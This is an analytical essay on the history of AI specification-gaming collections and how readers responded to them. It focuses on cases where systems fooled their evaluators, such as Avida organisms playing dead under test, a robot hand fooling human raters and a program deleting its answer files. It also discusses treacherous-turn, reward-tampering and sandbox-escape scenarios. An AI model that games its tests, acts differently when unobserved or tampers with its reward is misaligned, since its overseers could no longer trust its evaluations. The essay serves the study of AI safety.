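Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* examines a story that is probably untrue. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and never found an original source. The story seems to have grown out of a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network was only detecting brightness.

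Gwern wanted people to stop telling the story, partly because it was false and partly because of the impression it leaves. He fears that it promotes "complacency", by suggesting that AI systems are toys or that they fail in "easily diagnosed, visible, sometimes amusing ways". This is very nearly the amusing-framing explanation, and it comes from someone who supplied many of the amusing examples. (He has revised the essay over the years, so the passage may be later than the version that Krakovna used.)

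In place of the tank story, Gwern offers an appendix of "Alternative Examples", most of them about badly chosen rewards. He chose this kind of failure because he expects it to grow. Better data will usually fix a network that learned from unrepresentative photographs, but no amount of data will correct a wrong reward function, and a better algorithm will only pursue the wrong objective more effectively. He also makes the same point about hindsight as Lehman and colleagues, writing that "you can laugh" and call the mistake obvious once you have seen a reward hack, but not beforehand.

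Gwern's examples are as funny as anyone's. They include dolphins that were rewarded for finding rubbish in their tank and began to make it, and an online commenter's story of a Mars mission planning program that made the supplies last longest by killing two-thirds of the crew. He also includes the robot hand and CycleGAN, but doesn't separate them from cases like the soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and so vibrated against it as fast as it could.

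*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a post by Irpan from 14 February 2018, makes a different complaint. It opens with a claim he once made on Facebook. When people ask whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he thinks he is right at least 70% of the time.

His evidence includes three stories from other researchers, which Gwern reprints. An agent that was learning to navigate a room walked straight out of bounds, because ending the attempt carried no penalty and staying risked one. A robot arm that was supposed to reach a point above a table slammed the table so hard that it fell over. The point moved with the table and landed next to the arm. A simulated hand that was learning to hammer in a nail punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the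 nail.

Irpan admits that he heard these stories second hand and has seen no videos. He has taken to imagining reinforcement learning as "a demon that's deliberately misinterpreting your reward", which he finds a bit ridiculous but productive. This is close to the adversarial mindset that Lehman and colleagues later recommended, but Irpan was advising people who were trying to get their robots to work. His stories describe a technology that is hard to use for anything, which is, if anything, a reason to worry less about what it might do. Gwern, by contrast, took similar cases as a sign of trouble that would grow as the algorithms improved.

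Less of Olsson's own collection can be traced. In a later copy of Krakovna's list, Olsson shares credit with others for two examples. One is a four-legged robot that was meant to balance a ball on its back but dropped it into a leg joint. The other is Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that put its own name on valuable discoveries it hadn't made. Olsson shares the Eurisko credit with Stuart Armstrong, for a LessWrong post called *Examples of AIs behaving badly*. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* covers more than bad behaviour, since it includes surprising results "whether due to goal misspecification or successful optimization".

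### One row per case

Krakovna announced her list of about 30 entries on 2 April 2018, a few weeks after the preprint by Lehman and colleagues. Her announcement is short and has no jokes. She explains that she has gathered examples scattered across several lists as "a resource for AI safety research and discussion". She concedes that specification gaming is a "somewhat vague category", but says she means behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

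The list is a spreadsheet with one row per case. Each row has a title, a description, the original authors and source, a credit for whoever passed the example on, and sometimes a video. A copy in a public code repository, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 rows, the newest of them about work from 2021. Fourteen rows come from Lehman and colleagues' paper, and ten credit Gwern.

The rows are in alphabetical order, so dissimilar cases end up next to each other. The robot hand is between an agent that kills itself in the game Road Runner and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Ofria's organisms, listed under the title "Playing dumb", are between an ice hockey game in which a program made an opposing player disappear and an empty list that passed as a sorted one. Alphabetical order is about as neutral as possible, but it doesn't help readers notice which cases differ in kind.

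Most descriptions are a sentence or two long, and some match the fuller accounts better than others. The row on Ofria's experiment is one of the longest in *Specification Gaming Examples*, and it includes the organisms' second trick, doing the tasks only some of the time. But it doesn't name Ofria, and it says he aimed to limit the replication rate, when he wanted to separate speed from robustness to mutation. It also leaves out that Ofria eventually beat the second trick, which is how Lehman and colleagues end the story.

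The row on the robot hand describes the case in one sentence, in which the hand "pretends to grasp an object". OpenAI had said only that the hand appeared to be grasping. The row omits the white lines that fixed the problem and OpenAI's more general warning about policies that trick their evaluators. It links to the right announcement but names Christiano and colleagues' paper as the original source, although the hand isn't in that paper. In the row about the deleted files, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files", although only a single candidate deleted them, which is hardly learning.

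Shortening the stories didn't always make them milder, and in places it made the systems sound more purposeful than they had been. The rows mostly lack the information a reader needs to judge how serious a case is, such as how often the behavior occurred and how the experimenter found out.

Krakovna credits Ofria's case to Lehman and colleagues and to Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about it as a treacherous turn in 2021. The double credit suggests, but doesn't prove, that Muehlhauser pointed it out to her. The rows have no entry dates, so the case may have been on the list from the start or been added later. Four of the rows about Sims-style creatures credit the same paper alongside Janelle Shane, who writes a humorous blog about AI. She and Muehlhauser, who was worried about AI risk, took different things from the paper.

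### Counting the fooled evaluators

Krakovna doesn't separate fooled evaluators from other cases, so they have to be counted. The following count uses the test of the perfect instrument, a rule that isn't Krakovna's, and treats whatever happens under a simulation's faulty physics as having really happened there. By this rule, 12 of the 62 rows in *Specification Gaming Examples* describe evaluator fooling, and the other 50 describe loopholes or bugs.

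| Row | Evaluator | False reading |
|---|---|---|
| Playing dumb | Separate speed test | The organism isn't replicating |
| Robot hand | People watching one camera view | The hand is grasping the object |
| Goal classifiers | Program trained on pictures of success | The object is on the marker |
| Reward modeling: Hero | Learned reward model | The shot will hit the spider |
| Reward modeling: Montezuma | Learned reward model | The agent is getting the key |
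| Reward modeling: Private Eye | Learned reward model | The agent is capturing a suspect |
| Reward modeling: Pong | Learned reward model | An endless rally is good play |
| Program repair: files | Comparison with stored output | The output is correct |
| CycleGAN steganography | Network that checks for realistic maps | The map is an ordinary map |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Simulated contact sensor | The block is touching the sensor |
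| Eurisko: authorship | Record of who made what | The program made the discovery |
| Roomba | Bumpers on the front of the robot | The robot hasn't hit anything |

The first seven are fairly clear, and the last five are open to argument. The Roomba's owner wanted it to stop bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. A complete set of bumpers would have registered the collisions, so the rule counts this as a false reading, but he arguably just chose a bad measure. Leaving out all five gives a count of 7. Keeping them and adding the aircraft brake and a simulated cheetah, whose scores depended on numbers overflowing, gives 14. The share is therefore between 11% and 23%.

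Of the other 50 rows, about 20 depend on bugs in a game or a simulator, and most of the rest involve badly chosen measures. A few are hardly failures. In one, a robot arm with a disabled gripper hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open, which is a good result by most standards.

At least 5 of the 12 cases of evaluator fooling come from work that postdates the announcement, so the original list of about 30 could have included at most 7 of them. Five of the 12 credit Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had worked on the method that produced the robot hand. Only one of the 12 involved people being fooled. A reader who browsed the copy would have seen about four loopholes for every fooled evaluator, and nothing marked the difference. This mixing may have done as much as the humour to keep people from noticing evaluator fooling as a separate problem.

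The list contains a little humour. The cheetah's row includes the phrase "visual hilarity", and an agent in another row puts out fireballs "as if it has superpowers". Many rows read as "harmless curiosity" to someone who hasn't seen Krakovna's announcement, though that phrase doesn't describe what she wanted the list for.

The list doubled in its first two years, to about 60 entries in April 2020, and then almost stopped growing. The later copy has 62 entries and links at the top to a companion list about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. People still use the original list, and writers on LessWrong were linking to Krakovna's announcement as late as July 2026.

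### DeepMind's case against amusement

In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues built an argument from the list and published it on DeepMind's website. They called gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity" and opened with King Midas and a student who copies someone else's homework. They wrote that gaming is even "a good sign" for someone developing algorithms, but a problem for anyone who wants the intended result.

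Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego brick at one end of a spectrum. At the other end is Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were surprising, and both came from the same ability to search for whatever scores well. They differed in whether the designers had specified the task correctly, and Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to draw that line. Researchers were trying to build the ability to search this way, which helps to explain why nearly all of these collections describe the cases with admiration.

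Next they look for causes, which the list had not done. Shaping rewards, such as those along the boat's course, can change which behaviour is best, they explain, unless they are "potential-based". This means giving every situation s a value Φ(s) and paying the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′, where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. When the discounted payments are added up over T steps, everything in between cancels and leaves

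γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a long run the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the boat started, so going in circles earns no more of the extra reward than finishing the race. Ng and colleagues published this result in 1999, nearly two decades before the boat experiment.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that examples such as the robot that hooked its legs together show a problem that is not limited to simulators. They acknowledge that these examples "may seem amusing but less interesting" because the real world has no simulator bugs, but reply that the robot exploited an assumption its designers had made, probably without noticing, about how the world worked. They imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. A sufficiently clever agent might find one. As tasks become more complicated, designers will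 make more such assumptions, because nobody can think of every detail.

The argument works well against the idea that simulator bugs teach us nothing, but it is weaker as a prediction because it passes over how the robot found the bug. A simulated robot can safely make a huge number of attempts. A system controlling real traffic can't, so it would have to practise in a simulation first or reason well enough to find a flaw without trying everything. The argument's condition that the agent be "sufficiently clever" covers this, but leaves open how clever that is.

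Krakovna and colleagues also discuss reward tampering, which cannot happen in a closed simulation. In the real world, the objective is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, and an agent might be able to change it. The traffic system, for example, could get a better score for satisfying people's wishes by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They add that a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its reward as high as it liked. They describe specification gaming as "far from solved".

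"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" doesn't treat the cases as harmless curiosities. But its argument that they are more than amusing is about simulator bugs, where the score was usually an accurate record of what had happened in the simulation. It doesn't discuss Ofria's organisms, the deleted answer key or the photographs hidden in maps, and it mentions the robot hand in only one sentence, as an example of how human feedback can be inaccurate.

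## How readers took the collections, 2018 to 2021

When Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that simulator bugs were more than amusing, they were responding to a view many readers already held. Blogs, news articles and comment threads contain many examples of it, along with reactions from people who laughed and worried at once and from a few who had expected machines to behave this way all along. These people aren't a representative sample of readers. Anyone who shrugged, or who worried and told nobody, is missing from these sources, and people who comment on technology sites differ from people who don't. The sources therefore show how some readers interpreted the cases and which details caught their attention, but not how common each reaction was.

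### Delight, with some unease

In mid-April 2018, about five weeks after Lehman and colleagues' preprint appeared, Janelle Shane presented it to a general audience in *When algorithms surprise us*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness. She wrote that programmers sometimes find unexpected solutions annoying, "but often purely delightful". A few days later, Improbable Research, the organisation behind the Ig Nobel Prizes for comic science, published a short notice titled *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*. It reprinted the story of robots in the game NERO that wiggled their way up walls, and made no point about safety.

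Users of the discussion site MetaFilter discussed Shane's post in a thread called *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018). They can mark comments as favourites, which gives a crude measure of popularity. Forty-one users marked the "Lebowski theorem", a joke named after the idle hero of a Coen brothers film, which holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. Thirty-six marked a story about a lift controller that kept journey times down by never letting anyone in. Seven marked a comment explaining that some people fear superintelligence because it may resemble a reward-maximising program more than it resembles a person. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both jokes were posted within the first hour and the explanation only the next morning.

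One commenter, whose comment received 13 favourites, warned against taking words like "want" literally. The commenter argued that a model pursues whatever its programmers tell it to, and said of programmers who specified the wrong thing, "that's on you". Another insisted that there was no motivation involved and, really, no AI. These comments give the no-intent explanation some support, since both commenters treated the absence of a mind as a reason to look at the programmer instead of the program.

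The thread also discussed a fooled evaluator. Its first commenter asked how the programs could delete the answers, and thought it sounded like bad programming. Someone replied that all programming is this bad, because computers have by default trusted the programs they run. Weimer had made a similar complaint about trusting whoever supplies the tests. But the two commenters were discussing computer security, where the remedy is to protect the files, and neither asked what else a search for perfect scores might find.

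Coverage of Krakovna's list was similar, but somewhat more worried. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, written for electronics hobbyists, compares the systems to a devious child who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep. It calls the results "quite hilarious" and this way of training "fraught with danger". It treats tall creatures that fall over as amusing, but uses the words "More worryingly" to introduce an AI that classified mushrooms by the order in which they appeared and a skin cancer model that took a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy.

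The mushroom networks came from an evolution experiment in which no one was going to eat any mushrooms. The writer was apparently worried about a real person relying on such a system, which fits the low-stakes explanation. One reader, who was about to apply for a job in medical image analysis, commented that they kept thinking of these cases.

Jason Kottke's *How AI Agents Cheat* moves between jokes and catastrophe even faster. Kottke picked out a simulated species that bred in order to eat its young ("a doozy!"), then went straight on to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the universe into paperclip factories. He followed that with the Lebowski theorem, which makes the threat seem somewhat less serious. In a later update he added CycleGAN, whose hidden photographs reminded him of Magic Eye puzzles, so a general audience saw one of the fooled evaluators presented as a neat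 trick with pictures.

Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat* (2018) has a less cheerful headline, and some of its readers were less cheerful too. One half-remembered a saying that we should fear the AI that deliberately fails the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, rather than the one that passes it. Another recommended Lehman and colleagues' paper and complained that the media had covered DeepMind's list instead, despite all the work that had gone into the original. The paper described organisms that benefited from doing badly on a test, but nobody in the thread connected them with the saying.

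Late in 2018, Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* attributed renewed interest in the list to Twitter, where the game developer Jim Crawford and others had shared it. Kotaku, a games site, chose examples from games: Sonic passing through walls, a Tetris player that paused for ever to avoid losing, and a Q*bert player that found a bug worth a million points. The article ended with the hope that DeepMind's StarCraft player wouldn't find a way to cheat. The story of the tic-tac-toe memory bomb spread most widely. A tweet reproduced in New Savanna's *Machine creativity Zuckerberg style* (2019) mentions that the story appears in a recent book by the science writer Tom Chivers, and recommends the paper through an article in The Atlantic.

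The examples in Hackaday, Kotaku and Improbable Research are all ordinary loopholes or bugs. These suit short items better because a reader sees at once what went wrong, while Ofria's experiment takes a paragraph of background to explain. Someone who read only articles like these could easily have missed that any system had ever behaved differently under test than outside it. For that reader, the choice of examples would explain the lack of alarm better than the jokes would.

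### Readers who were already thinking about safety

Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers on his blog, did include Ofria's experiment. He recommended the paper by Lehman and colleagues as a source of stories that could make you "the life and soul of the party", but also called it thought-provoking and pointed readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He described both of the organisms' tricks and exclaimed that the organisms had withstood all attempts to kill them or switch them off, but left out Ofria's eventual fix. He quoted the paper's passage on AI safety, then closed by remarking that designers of digital tokens may also come to regret the incentives they set.

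Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, divided the paper's anecdotes into six kinds in *The many ways AIs behave badly* (2018). He called one kind "cheating on the test", and his example was playing dumb on a test in order to score higher later. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Krakovna gave such behaviour its own heading. Armstrong also told readers that these were things "current agents already" did, not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence.

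He was writing on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, so his audience was about as receptive as he could have found. The replies were friendly, but none discussed cheating on the test. Readers called the paper nice and the article fun, and one noted that it had been posted a month before. In the most substantial comment, a reader regretted the absence of driving genes, which cheat in sexual reproduction by getting themselves into more than half of the offspring.

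A reader of Krakovna's list on a related forum called the examples "great (and terrifying)". The reader's favourite was the agent that put out fireballs, which they compared to hacking the Matrix. The reader's fear was mixed with enjoyment, and the favourite example involved a fault in a simulated world rather than a fooled judge.

Other LessWrong users later assessed the list's importance. One called the examples "an absolute blast" but declined to rate the list as important, because it seemed obvious to them that things would go this way and they found it hard to see why people needed convincing ("but perhaps they do?"). Another used the list in conversation to explain the basics of AI risk. Before the list existed, this person had made up examples on the spot, confident that they were representative but unsure whether anything like them had happened, which weakened the point. A third valued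 the list as a "proof of concept".

These comments fit the explanation that the collections raised no alarm because readers already expected this behavior. People who had long believed that machines would exploit their instructions welcomed the verified stories and didn't report changing their minds.

### Krakovna's case for fun

Krakovna looked back on her list after readers had sent in 20 more examples, bringing the total to 50. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it, and more people were using it than she had expected. She attributed this to the common format, the open submissions and the list being fun. She said that people like reading about AI cheating, and she had seen many post their favourites on Twitter. She concluded that tools for explaining AI safety have more effect when they are "fun and easy for people to engage with".

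This reverses the amusing-framing explanation. On her account, humour brought the cases to people who would never have opened a paper on AI safety, so without it there would have been fewer readers to alarm. She is surely right that humour widened the readership, and Kotaku is a good example, but her evidence covers only that. Someone who likes a funny example enough to post it may never think about it again.

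She had also seen that people usually respond to a single example by saying that you can just close the loophole. She argued that this is harder to say when faced with 50 examples, because although any one loophole can look obvious in hindsight, 50 together show that closing them one at a time doesn't scale.

This is a good argument against the habit of patching. A skeptical reader could answer that researchers did fix many of these problems. Fifty examples, most of them loopholes, are good evidence that designers keep making mistakes, but weak evidence that a test can hide a mistake.

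Krakovna also used the list for research, to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. She counted the Q*bert bug as tampering because the fault lay in how the game implemented the score. But she wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. GenProg's candidate had arguably come close years earlier, when it deleted the files that its score depended on, and the paper she had drawn on included that story.

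### A treacherous turn, twenty years late

On 23 April 2021, Muehlhauser published a short post made up mostly of quotations, one from Bostrom and a longer one from Lehman and colleagues. Muehlhauser had formerly run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Some people had told him they found a treacherous turn unrealistic, apparently even for a machine far more capable than any in existence. He wrote that he had now learned that such a turn had "already happened at least once before", two decades earlier.

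Muehlhauser learned of the case from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Shulman had seen it as item 26 in a Chinese social media post, and then noticed that it had appeared in Lehman and colleagues' paper. By then the paper had been out for three years and had circulated on AI safety forums at least twice. Muehlhauser's learning of the case only through the Chinese list suggests that it had not stood out among the paper's other anecdotes.

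In a footnote, he distinguished the case from specification gaming in general, mentioning DeepMind's list as a contrast. He used "treacherous turn" to mean that a system, or part of one, learns to detect when someone is monitoring or testing it. It changes its behaviour during that time to hide properties its designers don't want, then shows them when nobody is checking.

Ofria's organisms meet this definition with their first trick, when they recognised the fixed input numbers and stopped copying themselves. Their second trick doesn't meet it, because an organism that does a task at random half the time hasn't detected anything. The other three cases of evaluator fooling also fall outside the definition. The robot hand would have hovered in the same place with nobody watching, the program that deleted the answer key did so whenever it ran, and CycleGAN behaved no differently when its judges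 were absent. Muehlhauser's category is therefore much narrower than evaluator fooling, and it covers the behaviour that should most trouble anyone who plans to approve an AI system based on a test.

The comments under his post show that even a sober presentation didn't alarm every reader. The first commenter asked whether this was really surprising, since people follow rules more often when someone is looking, and so do dogs. A later commenter found it more troubling that humans build such behaviour on purpose, as Volkswagen did with cars that recognised emissions tests. Another cited negotiating programs by Lewis and colleagues, which had learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could later concede it. That reader didn't think this was quite a treacherous turn, and it isn't one by Muehlhauser's definition, because the programs misled their opponents rather than a test.

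In 2022 someone added a closer parallel. Researchers had built a miniature environment in which an agent had to behave well in simulation before it could be deployed. Black-box optimisers, which like evolution try out whole strategies and keep those with the best results, produced agents that behaved well in the simulation and badly afterwards. This is some evidence that Ofria's experience wasn't peculiar to Avida, and that a system can come to behave this way without planning anything.

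On LessWrong, where a user had reposted Muehlhauser's main passage, commenters argued about whether it described a treacherous turn. One said it didn't, because anybody would expect organisms to evolve faster copying if they could. But the same commenter warned that suppressing each failed evasion and carrying on as before adds selection pressure towards evasions that the censor can't detect, and that safety engineers know people who don't learn from near misses eventually have an accident. The commenter thought a real treacherous turn, however, would give no such warning.

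The reply was that toy results like this "are exactly the kind of warning we'd expect to see". A superintelligence might give no warning, but if AI improves gradually, weaker systems should try the same thing first and fail, and people ought to watch for those failures. The replier did hope for more sophisticated ones. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the speed of progress, because a clumsy early attempt is useful as a warning only if there is a period when systems are capable enough to try but not yet to succeed.

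An objector, apparently the same one, then argued against the label. The organisms, the objector said, had only moved to the nearest strategy that Ofria hadn't blocked. They did no planning and had no model of the human opposing them, and neither they nor evolution seemed enough like an agent for the comparison to help. This is the plainest statement in these discussions that lack of intent made the case count for less, but the objection was to the name. The objector had already called for learning from near misses, and evidently thought that a mindless process could get past a censor.

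People have since repeated the case under its new description. In a later forum discussion, somebody asked for the strongest real-world evidence for claims about AI risk, and one answer listed Muehlhauser's post under "Treachery". The case reached the general press in 2024, when FinTech Weekly carried a news report on a review of AI deception in the journal *Patterns*. The report said that "AI organisms" had played dead to trick a test. "That's very concerning," said Park, who co-wrote the review, because a system that seems safe in testing might only be pretending. The report described Ofria's test of mutant programs as one meant to eliminate "AI systems" that replicate rapidly, and it mentioned neither his purpose nor his eventual fix.

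### The same story in 2005

Ofria's story had been in print since early 2005, when Zimmer told it near the end of his article for Discover. The article made the cover, and *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, congratulated him on it.

Zimmer's version is entertaining, but he also found something "unsettling" in the thought of such adaptable creatures on a university campus, and raised the question of quarantine. Richard Lenski, a biologist who used Avida in his research, answered that the organisms could exist only in Avida's own computer language and would "drop dead" anywhere else. Ofria, however, expected harmful computer viruses to evolve one day as his organisms had. "It's going to be scary", he said, and he thought it better to study them beforehand. He was worried about software that spreads rather than software that passes its tests.

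Readers mostly argued about topics other than evaluator fooling. A thread on the technology news site Slashdot, *Digital Life and Evolution*, opens with a summary that mentions the organisms' playing dead. One programmer welcomed this as an excuse to give anyone who called at three in the morning to say that a program had died. Much of the rest of the thread is about why sex evolved and whether God was responsible. Ofria wrote that he could think of several ways to design an evolving virus, but hoped they were hard enough to discover that there was still some time. A commenter who feared AI getting out of control wrote about the Terminator films and military robots, without mentioning the test the organisms had fooled. Someone who had studied AI replied, also without mentioning the test, that there were about a trillion things to worry about first.

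A letter in Discover, printed as *The very model of evolution?*, complained that Avida matched its makers' idea of evolution better than it matched living things. The Panda's Thumb also treated Zimmer's article as part of the dispute with creationists.

The 2018 anecdote collection can't explain why the case raised no alarm in the 17 years before it. Ofria's team published its research in 2001, a popular magazine told the story in 2005, and Muehlhauser reread it as a treacherous turn in 2021. For most of those 17 years, the treacherous turn was not a widely known idea, because Bostrom's book appeared only in 2014. After that, anyone could have connected the book with the magazine article, but a person worried about superintelligence had no particular reason to read an old magazine issue about Darwin.

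The collections may have helped to delay recognition during the last three years. Lehman and colleagues presented the case as a badly chosen measure, Krakovna's list gave it one row among dozens, and people who knew the idea of a treacherous turn evidently read it without noticing its significance. Armstrong's post suggests that the paper's jokes didn't prevent a more serious reading, since he picked out cheating on the test within weeks. The collections also kept the story available. Muehlhauser copied his full account of the experiment from Lehman and colleagues, and Shulman confirmed there that the item in the Chinese list was real.

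Readers tended to discuss the subject each story was used to illustrate: evolution in 2005, programming follies in 2018 and AI risk in 2021. That suggests that how a case is presented matters more to how readers respond than whether it is funny. But the audiences also changed, and readers of Muehlhauser's blog were more likely to be worried about AI already.

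## Stated alarm conditions and whether the cases met them

The best-known writing on AI risk from before March 2018, when Lehman and colleagues posted their preprint, contains no precise alarm condition, so it gave readers no exact test to apply to the cases. It does contain predictions and research problems that a reader could have used as alarm conditions, and the closest of these appeared only a few months before the collections.

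### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Bostrom set out the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. He imagines years of useful automation with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter machines, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. It becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, and they let it out. Once it is strong enough to win, it acts on its own values "without warning or provocation".

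A treacherous turn of this sort is useless as an alarm because people would see it too late. Bostrom was explaining why an alarm might never come, since all the evidence before the turn looks like good news and people who worried about earlier machines have repeatedly been wrong.

His objection to sandbox testing, which Muehlhauser quoted at the head of his 2021 post, is easier to use. Behaving well in the sandbox serves a friendly AI and an unfriendly one equally, so good behaviour there is poor evidence of which one you have. The standard rule for updating odds makes the point exactly:

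odds of unsafe after a pass = odds before × P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe).

If safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass one time in a hundred, a pass cuts the odds of danger a hundredfold, but if unsafe systems always pass too, it leaves the odds unchanged. Ofria's speed test moved from the first case towards the second. At first, a mutant that copied itself faster than its parent could not pass. Then organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, and fast mutants of that kind passed as easily as slow ones. The change in the odds depends only on the pass rates, so a test can lose its value without anyone or anything plotting against it.

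Ofria's case otherwise differs greatly from Bostrom's story, in which the AI waits until it is strong. Ofria's organisms never became strong and had nothing to wait for. They copied themselves when they could and had no other aim, if copying counts as an aim at all.

Bostrom warned readers not to interpret the treacherous turn too narrowly, and he gave two variants relevant to the collections. In one, an AI malfunctions in an "interesting or reassuring way" so that engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust its successor more. No one suspects a 50-instruction program of doing this, but an entertaining failure with a satisfying fix would not be evidence of safety in a system capable of staging it.

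In the other variant, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being helpful and making money, because it has no better method. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It need not have been pretending before that point. This is specification gaming that appears late. The robot hand is loosely similar, because it also found an unintended way to satisfy the people it was supposed to please, but it did so in training, where the researchers could still fix the problem.

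### Whether a clumsy deceiver would give itself away

Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad, human-level abilities), thought Bostrom had shown that doom was possible and then written as if it were likely. In a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one.

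Goertzel gave his positive argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His "Value Learning Thesis" is that a system will very probably come to hold human values if people teach it those values consistently and in real situations while its intelligence rises to the human level, and if it has little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests demand. He argued that for a learner with limited resources, having these values is easier than faking them, because they are complicated and a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. He compared this to people who settle in a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it. He allowed that the thesis might be truer of some designs than others. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a journal version, presents the thesis as "semi-formalized".

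Other people drew a sharper prediction from this, which they called the "sordid stumble". They predicted that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can lie well enough to hide them. If that is right, a clumsy early deception would be a useful warning. Goertzel himself proposed looking for such warnings through experiments on AIs below the human level, which he wrote could show "[u]nder what conditions" agents tend to make treacherous turns. Zimmer's magazine article had described one relevant result ten years earlier.

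That result gives Goertzel some support, since Ofria did catch the organisms, but it fits poorly with the claim about how hard faking is. Faking was easy because an organism had to falsify only the test's single measurement. The hand's judges saw a second or two of flat video, and hovering in front of an object is presumably easier to learn than picking it up. Goertzel was talking about human values, where a liar has to keep many things consistent, and the cases don't refute him there. But they do suggest that faking is harder when a test examines more, and most tests examine much less than a person's whole character.

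Goertzel's essay grew out of an argument by Richard Loosemore that would make the cases reassuring. Loosemore considered an AI that is told to "maximise human happiness" and proposes to put everyone on a dopamine drip, while fully understanding that this isn't what people mean. He asked why such a machine would not have behaved like that all along, for example by writing a sonnet when told to stack blocks. He argued that a system with this fault would fail so many simple requests that it could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. On that view, deleting the answer key is a sign of a program's stupidity, and the problem should fade as systems improve.

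The assumption that the fault would be visible on every task is weak. A system trained on a score misbehaves only where the score differs from what people intended. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, reward-trained agents learned to do backflips well with the same method that produced the hovering hand.

### The absent supervisor

The condition closest to Ofria's case is in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Krakovna wrote with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind in 2017. They noted that a test environment usually differs noticeably from where people will use a system, so a capable agent "could learn to 'fake' its way through tests" and then change its behaviour. They asked how to ensure that an agent behaves the same whether or not a supervisor is present, and gave the diesel emissions scandal as a real example.

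Their test of this is a small grid game. The agent loses a point for every step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile, and the agent is punished for stepping on the tile only when the supervisor is there. The supervisor has a 50% chance of being present in each round, and the agent can see from the start whether it is. The researchers also keep a second score, called the performance function, which they hide from the agent. It measures what they want, which is for the agent to behave the same way whether or not the supervisor is there.

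A little algebra shows why a reward-seeking agent fails. Suppose the shortcut saves k points and the punishment costs c, with c larger than k. When the supervisor is absent, crossing gains k. When the supervisor is present, crossing loses c − k. The best policy is therefore to cross only when nobody is watching. If the agent could not see whether the supervisor was there, crossing would change its score on average by

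k − c/2,

and for any punishment larger than 2k it would do best to keep off the tile altogether. The double standard depends on the agent having a visible cue, as the organisms did in Ofria's fixed input numbers. Hiding the cue would work better here than it did for Ofria. An agent that crosses at random, with probability q, changes its average score by q(k − c/2), which is still a loss. Ofria's organisms could profit from acting at random because a deleted mutant cost the population little, while a survivor could go on to multiply.

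Leike, Krakovna and colleagues did not describe this as a cause for alarm. They called their games "minimal safety checks", reasoning that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a toy world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. But they also wrote that failure was "to be expected" from the two standard learning agents they tried on problems of this type, because neither agent had a mechanism for handling such problems. Since they expected the agents to fail, the failures would not have alarmed them.

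Krakovna and Stuart Armstrong had both just been working on the absent-supervisor problem, and were among the people best placed to connect it with Ofria's organisms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* credits the problem to Armstrong, who picked out "cheating on the test" from the 2018 anecdotes within weeks. Muehlhauser's 2021 definition of a treacherous turn describes almost the same problem under a more frightening name.

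### Fire alarms and canaries

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) argues against waiting for a condition at all. It starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation was that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are calm. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone learns at the same time that leaving won't be embarrassing.

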